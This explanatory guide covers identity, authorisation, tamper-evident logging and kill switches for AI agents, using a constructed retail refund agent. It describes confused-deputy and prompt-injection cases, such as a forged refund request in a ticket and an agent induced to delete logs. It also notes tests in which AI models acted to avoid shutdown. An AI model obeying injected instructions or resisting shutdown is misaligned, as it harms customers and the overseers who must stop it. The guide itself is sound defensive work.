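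Delegation means that a person or agent passes part of its authority to an agent, on record. A customer who asks the refund agent to look into one order lets it read that order, without giving it a password or access to the rest of the account. According to NHIMG, a trade site on software identities, a system has to preserve a record of who authorised the delegation, what the agent can do under it, and when it ends.

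Identity and access controls enforce an organisation's decisions about its agent even when those decisions are bad. *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a response to a consultation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that an agent can authenticate correctly, stay within its authority and log every action, and still do serious harm if that authority permits unsafe behaviour.

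### Registering the agent

The first step is to enter the agent in a registry. IMDA recommends that one central system issue all agent identities and track their permissions, to prevent "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without anyone managing them as a whole. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that systems should refuse any agent or key not in the registry. This gives teams a reason to register their agents, because an unregistered agent cannot do anything useful.

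There is no settled list of what an entry should contain. The NIST concept paper behind the consultation, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks which details are essential and whether they should be fixed or change with each task. For the constructed agent, the retailer could record its identifier, its owner (the head of customer service), its purpose, its three tools with the limits on each, and the current version of its model and instructions. The entry should also list every outside system where the agent has an account, so that the retailer doesn't have to search for them when it retires the agent.

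A registry does not reveal agents that nobody registered. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out that anyone who can call an AI service can create an agent. They suggest comparing the code that builds agents, the programs running and the credentials issued to find mismatches. An agent that exists in code but never runs is harmless, but a running program with a credential that appears in no code needs investigating. Their employer, Aurite AI, develops control software for agents. It has written a scanner for this purpose but has not connected it to its running system, so there are no results on how many forgotten agents the scanner finds.

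### Choosing whose identity the agent uses

An organisation can let an agent use an account shared with other programs, the credentials of the person it works for, or an identity of its own.

| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Quick to set up, with one account to maintain | Logs do not show which program acted, and one stolen key exposes them all |
| The user's own credentials | No new permissions to design, and the agent can reach nothing that the user cannot | Logs show the agent's actions as the user's, and the agent gets everything the user may do |
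| Separate agent identity | Logs name the agent, and the owner can limit or cancel its access alone | More keys and set-up for each agent, and the log must still record the user |

A shared account is a poor choice for the refund agent, because the retailer could not cut off the agent without cutting off every other program on it. The cyber agencies also warn that attackers can steal keys that an organisation shares between agents or never changes. A shared account is tolerable for a few programs that only read public data.

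An agent that logs in with the user's own credentials can access only what that user can. This would prevent the problem in the agencies' example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. But as Oswal and Cadeddu note, nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the person's in later logs. If the agent deletes a meeting, the log shows that the employee deleted it.

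The three government documents all call for a separate identity for the agent. IMDA adds that the organisation should record the capacity in which the agent acts, such as independently or on behalf of a particular user. The constructed agent acts for a named customer when that customer has logged in. When someone only writes from an email address, the retailer has no proof of who they are, so it should record that the agent acted independently and perhaps apply a lower refund limit.

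### Deciding how much access to give, and for how long

Least privilege for the refund agent would mean that it can read only the order in the current ticket, refund only the card used for the payment and email only the customer who placed the order. Permissions are often broader because nobody has thought about which individual records a tool can reach. Another of the cyber agencies' examples is an email assistant that can write to any inbox, though it probably needs access to only one.

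The narrowest set of permissions for an agent is hard to define when nobody can fully predict what it will need, a difficulty Booth and colleagues raised with respondents. Oswal and Cadeddu's approach is to refuse any action that no rule permits and record the attempt, so that an operator can review it and decide whether to allow the action in future. This makes it practical to start with narrow permissions, but an operator who grants every request will gradually recreate the broad access that the restrictions were meant to prevent.

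Access can be standing, meaning a credential works until someone cancels it, or granted for one task at a time. In the constructed example, a thief with a standing refund credential could pay out $2,400 an hour at the agent's normal pace, and might well go faster. A credential for one refund of up to $40 that expires after five minutes limits the loss to $40. It gives much less protection if the attacker controls the agent itself, because the agent can keep requesting new credentials.

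Standing access is simpler than checking each action and has fewer parts that can fail. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge the drawbacks of their own system, in which each action has to wait for a network round trip, a policy check and a write to storage. If the checking service fails, every agent that depends on it stops. Each agent also needs a helper program to obtain and renew credentials, which has been the biggest obstacle to adoption. They consider checks inside the agent's own program sufficient when its actions are few and fixed, it stays within one organisation's systems, and no outsider will need evidence of what it did.

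The refund agent can take only a few actions, but customers and card companies will dispute some of its payments, so the retailer has a reason to accept the extra cost. How much harm the extra machinery prevents is unknown. Oswal and Cadeddu report no measured outcomes for their system, which runs only in a small number of private pilots.

The retailer could combine the two kinds of access by giving the agent standing permission to read the returns policy and per-ticket permission to read an order or pay a refund. This fits the cyber agencies' advice to issue credentials for high-impact actions at the moment they are needed. The agencies also recommend checking identity and authority centrally at every request. If the head of customer service lowers the refund limit at noon, the new limit applies to the next refund. Staff can use the same check to cut the agent off in an emergency.

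### Following one refund through the checks

Suppose that a customer of the constructed retailer reports that a $40 kettle arrived broken.

1. The customer logs in to the retailer's website and opens a ticket for order 5512. The login service authenticates the customer.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the retailer's authorisation server and presents the ticket. The server returns a token, which is a signed digital statement of what the holder may do. It names customer 20871 as the user and the refund agent as the party acting. Its scope is to read order 5512 and refund up to $40 to the card that paid, and it expires in five minutes.
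3. The agent reads the order, accepts the customer's account and sends the payment system a request for $40 with the token attached.
4. The payment system verifies the token's signature and expiry time. It confirms that the program on the other end of the connection is the agent named in the token and that the agent is still in the registry. It then compares the order, amount and card with the token's scope, and looks for an earlier refund on the same order.
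5. The payment system pays or refuses, and sends an entry to the log in either case.

In step 4, the agent's identity has to come from the connection, which the agent secures with its key. Oswal and Cadeddu warn against taking it from a label in the message, because the agent could then choose its own identity. Without the search for an earlier refund, the agent could refund the same kettle twice during the five minutes its token stays valid.

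The agent's authority to pay a refund cannot come from the customer's login, because customers are not allowed to issue refunds. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. IMDA also allows an organisation to combine permissions set by a user with permissions attached to the agent's role. Here, the customer's login determines which order the agent may read, and the retailer's rule allows the agent to refund it. The retailer should record both so that a reviewer can see where each permission came from.

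None of these checks establishes that the kettle was broken. A customer who lies convincingly will get a properly authenticated, authorised and logged refund.

### What OAuth and SPIFFE contribute

Step 2 relies on OAuth, a standard that specifies how to create, protect and deliver tokens that give a program limited access. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools, uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation and follows the draft of version 2.1. According to NIST, many uses of agents fit patterns that organisations already use to delegate access. Tokens need protection because a thief may be able to use them, and in September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting them from misuse.

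An agent can prove its identity using SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs. SPIRE is software that implements it. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, which uses this approach, the identity service checks properties that a program cannot choose for itself, such as where it runs and under which account. If these match the expected values, the service issues a credential that lasts only minutes. Nobody has to store a permanent password in the agent's files, and the organisation can withdraw the identity by not renewing the credential.

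SPIFFE identifies the program but does not determine what it may do or for which customer. OAuth tokens can carry that information, so the two standards work best together. Even then, agents cause three problems that neither standard fully solves.

Scopes are usually static, as IMDA notes, but an agent may need permissions that change with the task and the risk. A scope called "issue refunds" covers both a $40 refund and a $4,000 one. The constructed token avoids this by specifying the order and the amount, but the retailer has to build a payment system that can process those details. Booth and colleagues list another standard that may help, Next Generation Access Control, which bases decisions on attributes of users and data and can update its rules in response to events.

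An agent that serves several users is harder still to restrict, because existing systems usually assume one individual behind each login. Suppose a personnel manager and a team leader share an agent, and only the manager is allowed to see salaries. If the agent retains a salary from the manager's session, it could later reveal it to the team leader without reopening the salary file, so no access check would take place. Booth and colleagues raise the related problem that combined data may be more sensitive than any of its sources. The safest arrangement is a separate token and separate memory for each user, although the agent then learns less from one conversation to the next.

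When agents create sub-agents, it can become unclear who authorised what. NHIMG gives the example of one agent that delegates to a second, which then calls a third. OAuth has patterns for one party to act on behalf of another, but they do not fully settle who is accountable along such a chain. If the refund agent shared its token with a sub-agent that checks deliveries, only the refund agent would appear in the log, but if the sub-agent had its own token, the link to the customer could be lost.

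The cyber agencies would forbid agents to start unapproved delegations that lack an expiry time and a record of each grant. The retailer could also require that each token in the chain carry no more authority than the one before it and expire no later. IMDA recommends a stricter default, under which authorisations are generally non-transferable.

A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST that the identity and access layer is "still maturing in its use and deployment". The group sees a gap between the detailed control people expect from this layer and what organisations have implemented.

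### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone induces to misuse its authority. The program carries out an action that it has permission to perform but the person requesting it does not.

In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and sends the agent carefully written requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that an ordinary user could not, and no alert goes off.

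The logs look legitimate because each entry is accurate. The procurement agent did make the change, with a valid credential and permissions it held. But the logs don't show where the request came from. An auditor who searches for unknown users or refused attempts will find nothing, and may notice the fraud only when a supplier complains or the accounts fail to balance.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST considers a combination of controls necessary against this attack. Delegation ensures that a request carries the authority of whoever made it, and least privilege reduces what the attacker can gain. The rules on what the agent may do should also be separate from the model that decides what to attempt, and fixed logic should apply them so that clever wording cannot change whether an action is allowed.

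In the constructed example, an attacker could write in a ticket that the agent must also refund order 7731 to a new card. The model might attempt the refund, but the payment system would reject it because the token covers only order 5512 and the card that paid for it. The defence is weaker when the forged request is for something the agent is allowed to do. If the procurement agent receives purchase requests through the compromised tool, a plausible request in a real employee's name and below the payment limit could still succeed.

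### Keeping the logs out of the agent's reach

In the agencies' patching scenario, an insider outside the privileged IT group asked an update agent to clean up the firewall logs. The organisation had given the agent broad write access across the file system, far more than it needed to install patches, which let it delete the logs. The agent was therefore a confused deputy, and its mistake destroyed evidence. If its own log had been on the same file system, the same permission would have let it delete that too.

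The agencies recommend running agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete log or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. Instructing the agent to leave the logs alone would not be enough. Because the agent cannot write to the logs, the systems it calls can supply the entries, as the payment system does in the constructed example. The agent can still keep its own notes, and a difference between those notes and the payment record would be a useful warning.

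Many systems also make tampering detectable by chaining log entries together. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) describes a log in which each entry's fingerprint is calculated from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If eₙ is the content of entry n, its fingerprint is hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ), where SHA-256 is a standard function for computing fingerprints and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone changes an old entry, the recorded fingerprints from that entry onward no longer match the recalculated ones.

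Checking such a chain takes little time. Khan and K S's prototype verified about 126,000 entries a second. If the refund agent generated five entries for each of its 1,200 daily tickets, a system that fast could check the day's 6,000 entries in about a twentieth of a second.

Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all the fingerprints. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore sign each entry with a key held in a separate service, and they let customers verify exported records without the vendor's systems. They concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the log, and that only someone holding an earlier copy could prove it, so the retailer could send its auditors a daily copy. Somebody also has to confirm that the verification runs, since one verifier Oswal and Cadeddu built checked nothing for fifty days while reporting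 that it was ready.

### What the audit trail must contain

An audit trail has to let a reviewer reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. An entry for the hypothetical kettle refund could look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:07 |
| Agent | Refund agent, instructions version 14 |
| Acting for | Customer 20871, logged in |
| Origin of the request | Ticket 30419 |
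| Authority | Token 88412, refund rule version 6, no human approval required |
| Action | Refund of $40 for order 5512 to the card that paid |
| Decision | Allowed |
| Outcome | Paid, payment reference 7719 |
| Link | Fingerprint of the previous entry |

The entry includes the versions of the rules and instructions because both change. A reviewer who looks at the refund six months later needs to know which limit applied when it was issued. If a person approved the refund, the entry should name that person.

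The decision and the outcome need separate fields because a request does not always succeed. In the coding sessions that Khan and K S examined, 40 of 3,548 attempted file changes never took effect, and a log of requests alone would have shown them as done. If the retailer relied on such a log, it would tell a customer that the money is on its way even when the payment has failed.

The trail should also cover more than completed actions. The cyber agencies recommend logging changes to identities and privileges, the tools the agent used and the information it retrieved. They want exchanges between agents kept in a single log, because an investigator who has to piece together records from several systems may be unable to tell which agent caused an error.

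### Privacy limits on logging

A detailed log can become a security problem. Khan and K S, who work at Intel, searched the raw logs of 45 coding-agent sessions and found strings resembling credentials in 1,326 of 102,233 records, across 16 sessions. Many of these may have been false alarms or repeats. The search produced 208 high-confidence matches, which came from five distinct tokens. But one working token can be enough to let someone who reads the log impersonate the token's holder.

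Their prototype filters the data before storing anything. By default it leaves out messages, commands and tool outputs, and it replaces anything that resembles a credential with a placeholder. The resulting log contained no credential matches and was 20% of the size of the raw records. Oswal and Cadeddu apply a similar rule to actions their system does not recognise. They store the names of the parameters, such as "recipient" or "amount", but not the values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

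The cyber agencies, by contrast, recommend monitoring prompts, memory and the agent's internal reasoning. Investigators may need that material, because a log without message text could show that the refund agent made a strange request, but not that a customer's message contained hidden instructions.

The retailer could store the messages separately from the permanent audit trail. The audit trail would hold entries like the one above, with a customer number instead of a name, a reference instead of a card number, and no usable token. The retailer would let fewer people read the messages and set an early date for deleting them. Because the permanent entry identifies a message only by its ticket number, the retailer could delete the message without breaking the chain of fingerprints.

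Data protection law may require an arrangement like this. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets an organisation process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as necessary. The law still applies if the log replaces names with customer numbers, because the retailer can look the numbers up. The retailer therefore needs a stated reason for each field and a retention period for each data store.

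### Removing identity and access at retirement

When the retailer retires the refund agent, it should stop issuing the agent tokens, remove the agent's accounts and permissions everywhere, and then confirm that the payment system refuses its old credentials. Tokens that last five minutes will expire on their own, but accounts with outside companies, such as an email provider, may stay open for years if nobody closes them.

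Booth and colleagues suggest that the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, could do the same for agents. It works only with systems that support it, so someone still has to go through the list in the registry. Any sub-agents and any credentials that the retired agent shared with other programs need the same treatment.

The retailer should keep the registry entry and mark it as retired, so that reviewers can still trace old log entries to an agent and its owner. It should never give the same identifier to a new agent, because a reviewer could then confuse the two. If the agent's owner, the head of customer service, leaves, someone else has to take over the agent or the retailer should withdraw its access.

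### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is trying to show how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper in February 2026 and accepted comments from 5 February to 2 April. The paper proposes a project that would build example systems from commercially available products and publish a practical guide. Its questions cover how to identify and authenticate agents, handle delegation, bind an agent's actions to a human authorisation, and limit the damage after a prompt injection.

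The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In its response, the identity company Spruce Systems (2026) proposed giving each agent's operating environment an identity and a set of capabilities, so that authentication and authorisation form one boundary around the agent. NIST found that enterprises and identity providers agreed that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them. The providers have a commercial interest in this conclusion, since many are building products for agent identities.

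NIST has since begun a series of blog posts. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* for giving agents a strong identity foundation. On 27 October, Booth (2026) set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's summary of them is that every agent should have an accountable identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, and that its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its actions should also go into a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

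The NCCoE project was still at an early stage in November 2026, when its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026. The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments, opened an online resource hub, and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. The demonstrations and the practice guide are still to come.

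The concept paper limits the first phase to agents inside an organisation, which can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, although the October principles also cover consumer uses. The hypothetical retailer will probably encounter outside agents before the guide appears, when customers start using their own AI assistants to ask for refunds.

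## Detecting a fault and stopping the agent

Access limits restrict what an agent can do in one action, but an agent can stay within them and still repeat the same mistake all day. Suppose a faulty change to the example refund agent's instructions makes it pay a wrong $40 refund on every ticket. The payment system accepts each refund because it carries a valid token, names a real order and goes to the card used for that order. The loss depends on how soon somebody notices and whether they stop every part of the agent.

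### What a stop has to cover

An agent usually consists of several parts on different systems, so ending the program that runs it may leave other parts working.

| Part | If staff overlook it | How to halt it |
|---|---|---|
| Running process | The agent carries on with its current work | End the program |
| Credentials | Any surviving copy of the agent can still pay refunds | Stop issuing tokens, and have the payment system refuse existing ones |
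| Network access | A process that staff cannot end still reaches other systems | Block its connections |
| Queued jobs | Payments and emails that the agent has already handed over go out later | Hold the queues |
| Sub-agents | They continue with tokens of their own | Trace what the agent started and stop that too |
| Automatic restarts | The hosting system starts a fresh copy | Turn off restarts before ending the process |

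Hosting software often restarts a program that ends unexpectedly, because a restart fixes many crashes. If staff stop the refund agent before turning off automatic restarts, it may start again with the same faulty instructions. They should also save the agent's working memory before stopping it, because investigators may need that memory to find the cause of the fault.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may start secondary tasks and sub-agents that operators cannot always see. The hypothetical refund agent has no tool for creating other agents, so the retailer can rule out sub-agents by checking its three tools. If an agent can create others, each sub-agent's token should identify its parent so that staff can cancel all the tokens together.

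In tests, some AI models have acted to avoid being shut down, so the kill switch must be outside the agent's control. The agent should not be able to edit the switch's settings, use the credentials that operate it or decide whether to obey it. An instruction such as "stop when an operator asks" is not enough, because the agent could ignore it. Staff should also confirm that the agent has stopped by checking the payment system's log, not the agent's own report.

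### What each delay costs

The constructed agent handles one ticket a minute, so the fault costs $40 for every minute until the last wrong refund:

loss = $40 × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

If detection takes 30 minutes, the decision 10 and the stop 5, the agent pays 45 wrong refunds, or $1,800.

That figure is right only if the stop works. Suppose staff disable the agent's login but overlook the process already running. The process holds a token valid for another 60 minutes, and the payment system checks only the token's signature and expiry time. The agent then pays 60 more refunds, for a total of 105, or $4,200. Tokens that cover a single refund would prevent this, as would a payment system that checks the registry before every payment.

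The table shows what the retailer would save on the $4,200 by making one change at a time.

| Change | Minutes saved | Money saved |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the agent's tokens from the moment of the stop | 60 | $2,400 |
| Cut detection from 30 minutes to 15 | 15 | $600 |
| Cut the decision from 10 minutes to 5 | 5 | $200 |
| Cut the stop from 5 minutes to 1 | 4 | $160 |

The leftover token costs the retailer more than the other three delays combined, and one extra check at each payment would fix it. After that fix, detection accounts for two-thirds of the remaining loss. A checklist that only requires staff to disable an agent within 60 seconds would save the retailer just $160, because it limits the shortest delay.

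People are too slow to detect a fault and stop an agent that acts much faster than they do, so its owner has to rely on spending limits and automatic triggers. People then decide only whether to restart it.

### Detecting the fault sooner

To detect this fault, the retailer should monitor the share of tickets that end in a refund, where the change is clearest. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests routing an agent's requests through a gateway. Software there can look for sudden spikes in the rate of requests, unusually large data transfers and repeated refusals of permission. These are useful signs of an attack, but checking for them might not reveal the refund fault, because the faulty agent still handles one ticket a minute and reads one order at a time, and no system refuses its requests.

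Suppose the agent normally refunds half of its tickets, or $1,200 an hour, and the retailer has set an alert to trigger when the past hour's refunds reach $1,800. Once the fault begins, each minute adds a $40 refund to the hourly total, while refunds averaging $20 a minute pass out of the one-hour window. The total therefore rises by $20 a minute and takes 30 minutes to trigger the alert.

An alert that fires after n consecutive refunds would be faster. If half of all tickets normally end in a refund and each outcome is independent of the last, the probability that a new run of at least n refunds begins at any given ticket is (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹. At 1,200 tickets a day, the expected number of false alarms is 1,200 × (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ per day.

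| Refunds in a row before the alert | Most the fault can cost before the alert | False alarms in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $400 | About one every two days |
| 15 | $600 | About one every 55 days |
| 20 | $800 | About one every five years |

On these figures, a threshold of 15 halves the detection time but causes six or seven false alarms a year. Real tickets are not independent, though. If a warehouse ships a batch of broken kettles, 15 customers in a row may deserve their money back. The retailer should therefore expect more false alarms than the table shows, and should test the rule on several months of past tickets before relying on it.

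The rule can also miss a fault that causes the agent to refuse honest customers and pay dishonest ones, because the agent might still refund about half of its tickets. The retailer would learn of this only from complaints or from checking individual decisions. An employee who promptly checks every tenth ticket would take at most about ten minutes to come across a fault that affects all tickets. At two minutes per ticket, these checks take four staff hours a day, the same as reviewing the riskiest 10%. They have to be separate from that review because it may never include an ordinary $40 refund.

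The six agencies add that operators should prioritize reviewing cases in which a guardrail intervened or a person refused an action. Several refusals of the same kind can be the first visible sign of a fault, though a single refusal may be routine.

### Triggers and graded responses

An automatic trigger acts without waiting for a person to decide. The agencies recommend "trigger-action protocols" that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. Shutting the agent down at every alert would often interrupt its work needlessly if many alerts are false, so the response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how far the problem could spread.

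| Response | When it fits | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The signal is weak or ambiguous | Slow it from 60 tickets an hour to 10 while someone looks |
| Pause | A fault is likely but the cause is unknown | Take no new tickets, and keep its memory and queue intact |
| Remove a tool | The fault affects one kind of action | Withdraw refunds, but let it read orders and draft replies for staff |
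| Revoke credentials | An attacker may control the agent, or the process will not end | Have the payment and email systems refuse it |
| Isolate | A compromise could spread, or investigators need the running process | Cut its connections but leave it running |
| Shut down one agent | The fault is serious and narrower steps do not contain it | End the process, turn off restarts and pass tickets to staff |
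| Shut down all agents | The fault lies in something they share, such as a model or an identity service | Stop every agent that depends on the shared part |

For the constructed fault, removing the refund tool is probably the best response once staff know the cause. It stops the loss, and the agent can still save staff some time by summarising each order. If staff don't yet know the cause, pausing the agent is safer, because the same fault may also affect the emails.

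A throttle limits losses while staff decide whether to stop the agent. Suppose the alert goes off after 10 refunds in a row and automatically slows the agent to 10 tickets an hour. If staff then take 10 minutes to decide and 5 to stop it, the agent pays only two or three more refunds, bringing the total to about $500. At full speed it would have paid 15 more, bringing the total to $1,000. A false alarm would delay about a dozen customers by a few minutes, which the retailer can accept every other day.

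Throttling the agent does not reduce the loss when a ticket count triggers the pause. If the retailer waited for 15 refunds in a row before pausing the agent, a slower agent would take longer to reach 15 but would still pay out $600.

Shutting down all agents requires knowing which ones exist and what they share. Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert told IT Brew that organisations should inventory their agents and divide them into small groups that existing cloud controls can manage. An organisation can then cut off one group while the others keep running. Some suppliers are also moving this function into hardware. In September 2026, Nvidia launched Sentry, a product designed to monitor agents and quarantine any that go outside their boundaries.

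### Who may press the switch

The employees on shift should be able to stop the refund agent without asking anyone. The agent runs 20 hours a day, including hours when its owner, the head of customer service, is off work. If an employee has to wake the owner first, the ten-minute decision could easily take an hour and cost $2,400.

Employees may hesitate because they fear blame for a needless stop, so the retailer should tell them how little one costs. In the constructed example, staff must handle one ticket a minute while the agent is stopped, and each ticket takes two minutes. If staff time costs $30 an hour, a needless stop costs about $1 a minute, compared with $40 a minute for a fault that continues. On these figures, stopping the agent is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above about 1 in 40. The estimate leaves out customers' annoyance at waiting, but stopping on a suspicion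 would still be justified even with a large allowance for that.

Restarting should be harder than stopping. The owner should approve it after somebody has found the cause, and the agent could run at the throttled rate for the first hours. Shutting down all agents should also require more authority than stopping one, since it interrupts work in departments that the employee knows nothing about. The audit trail should record every use of the switch, because an attacker or an angry employee could use it to disrupt the business.

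Deciding who has authority to stop an agent is harder when a vendor supplies it. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should hold the kill switch when AI is built into other business software. Each can hold a separate switch. A vendor that hosts the refund agent can end its process, while the retailer controls the payment system and can refuse the agent's requests without calling the vendor. The retailer should insist on keeping its own switch, and the contract should state how quickly the vendor must act on a request to end the process.

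The vendor can also stop the agent for its own reasons, and the customer may have no say. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* cites a survey in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services because the US government might cut off cloud services to Europe. Proton, which ran the survey, sells European alternatives to American services, so the figure needs some caution. But a customer that depends on one supplier needs another way to do the work if the service is cut off.

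### Leaving unfinished work in a safe state

A stop can interrupt a ticket at any point. For the constructed refund agent, what staff should do next depends on how far the ticket had got:

- If the agent has read the order but not decided, the ticket goes back to the queue for a person.
- If it has decided but not requested the payment, staff discard the decision, because the fault may have caused it.
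- If it has requested the payment but received no answer, staff look up the order in the payment system before doing anything else. Repeating the request could pay the customer twice.
- If it has paid but not emailed the customer, staff check the refund before they write.

Staff can do this only if they can see which steps the agent had finished on each ticket. The payment log shows which refunds went through, but the ticket system has to record the other steps as the agent completes them. If this information is stored only in the agent's memory, ending the process destroys it.

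In a planned stop for maintenance, the agent can finish its current ticket. After a fault, it should stop at once, although for the refund agent the difference is only one ticket and $40. The choice is harder for long jobs. An agent that stops halfway through moving 10,000 customer records may leave two incomplete copies, and finishing the job may be as risky as abandoning it. Its designers should divide such a job into small steps that each leave the records usable.

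Switching an agent off is not always safe. If an agent adjusts the cooling in a data center, a sudden stop could let the computers overheat. Its safe state might be a fixed setting that keeps the building cold at extra cost. The six agencies recommend "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps part of its function when another part fails.

The retailer also has to deal with new tickets, because with one employee on duty at night, the backlog would grow by 30 tickets an hour. An automatic message should tell customers when a person will reply. Staff should write it in advance and send it from a system that does not depend on the agent.

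### Rehearsing the stop

A rehearsal shows whether the procedure works and how long it takes. The agencies recommend developing and testing procedures to detect a compromised agent, contain it and recover. The retailer in the constructed example could connect a copy of its agent to a dummy payment system, introduce the $40 fault without warning the staff on shift, and record the times of the first wrong refund, the alert, the decision and the last wrong refund.

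The clock should run until the payment system records the last refund. In the example with the leftover token, staff would believe they had stopped the agent after 45 minutes, but the log would show payments for another hour. Stopping the clock at the button press would hide the most expensive fault in the procedure.

The retailer should hold some rehearsals under bad conditions, for example at night, while the owner is on holiday, or with the vendor's control panel unavailable. It should also briefly stop the live agent at a quiet hour, because a test copy may have different restart settings. At one ticket a minute, a ten-minute stop delays about ten customers.

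### Objections to kill switches

Garrett Gross, a security officer at the access-control company Portnox, objects in SC Media that a kill switch acts only after the agent has done harm. He wants systems to check every request and automatically revoke an agent's access the moment its behaviour departs from policy. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has also called a kill switch "not enough" and urged continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed human-controlled switches for emergencies.

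The strength of this objection depends on whether the harm builds up or happens all at once. The faulty refund agent would pay out $48,000 in a full day, so stopping it after 45 minutes prevents $46,200 of the loss. If the agent emailed the entire customer list to a stranger, stopping it a minute later would achieve almost nothing. Only narrower access or an approval checkpoint could have prevented the leak. Gross's proposal is also less of an alternative than he suggests, because automatically revoking one agent's access is itself a graded stop that needs a threshold and produces false alarms.

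Another objection is that a stop can halt services that other people depend on. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent itself. The executive recommends keeping a map of these connections and being able to revoke one agent's credentials without affecting anything else.

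This is a good argument against having only one large switch. Stopping agents individually largely avoids the problem, provided each has its own identity. Stopping one agent can still disrupt others that rely on its work, so the map should show these dependencies.

Jason Rebholz, a co-founder of the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today" because people use so many different models and agents. He advises organisations to control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's. His objection does not apply to the retailer, which only needs to stop agents on its own systems.

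Graded stopping helps little when authority over the agent is divided. A retailer with seven levels of response still cannot end a process on a vendor's computers, and the vendor cannot see whether the refunds are correct. They have to agree in advance who will act and what evidence is needed to act.

Most of the critics work for companies that sell security or data products, and none gives figures on how quickly organisations stop faulty agents or how much harm that prevents. Their design arguments are reasonably sound, but the size of the benefit is unknown outside constructed examples like this one.

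### Stopping an agent and shutting down a model

Political proposals for kill switches mostly concern AI models. A deployed agent is one organisation's program, and it typically sends requests to a model that a developer runs for many customers. A retailer can stop its refund agent while the model continues to serve everyone else. If the developer shuts down the model, every agent that relies on it can no longer choose its next step, and the retailer may still have queued payments and half-finished tickets. A developer also cannot switch off copies of a model that other people run on their own computers.

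**European Union.** Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a kill switch for a deployed system. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The hypothetical refund agent is probably not high-risk, since the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include refunds for shop purchases.

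The requirement does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 14 calls for a stop button, although TechRadar's contributor argues that EU regulation relies on continuous testing and monitoring, with no red button. That description is true of Article 55, which covers the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

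Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill is about models and their developers. It would cover a company that offers an AI system to others if developing the system took computing that cost more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

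Such a company would have to be able to stop the system from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring graded measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

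After a "covered incident", the department could order proportionate action. These incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the company would carry out the order, and the government would have no switch of its own. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

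The hypothetical retailer would not be covered, but the developer of its model might be. After an order, the developer would have to notify users "to the extent practicable", with no minimum notice. The retailer might learn of a shutdown only when its agent stops working, which is another reason to plan for the backlog.

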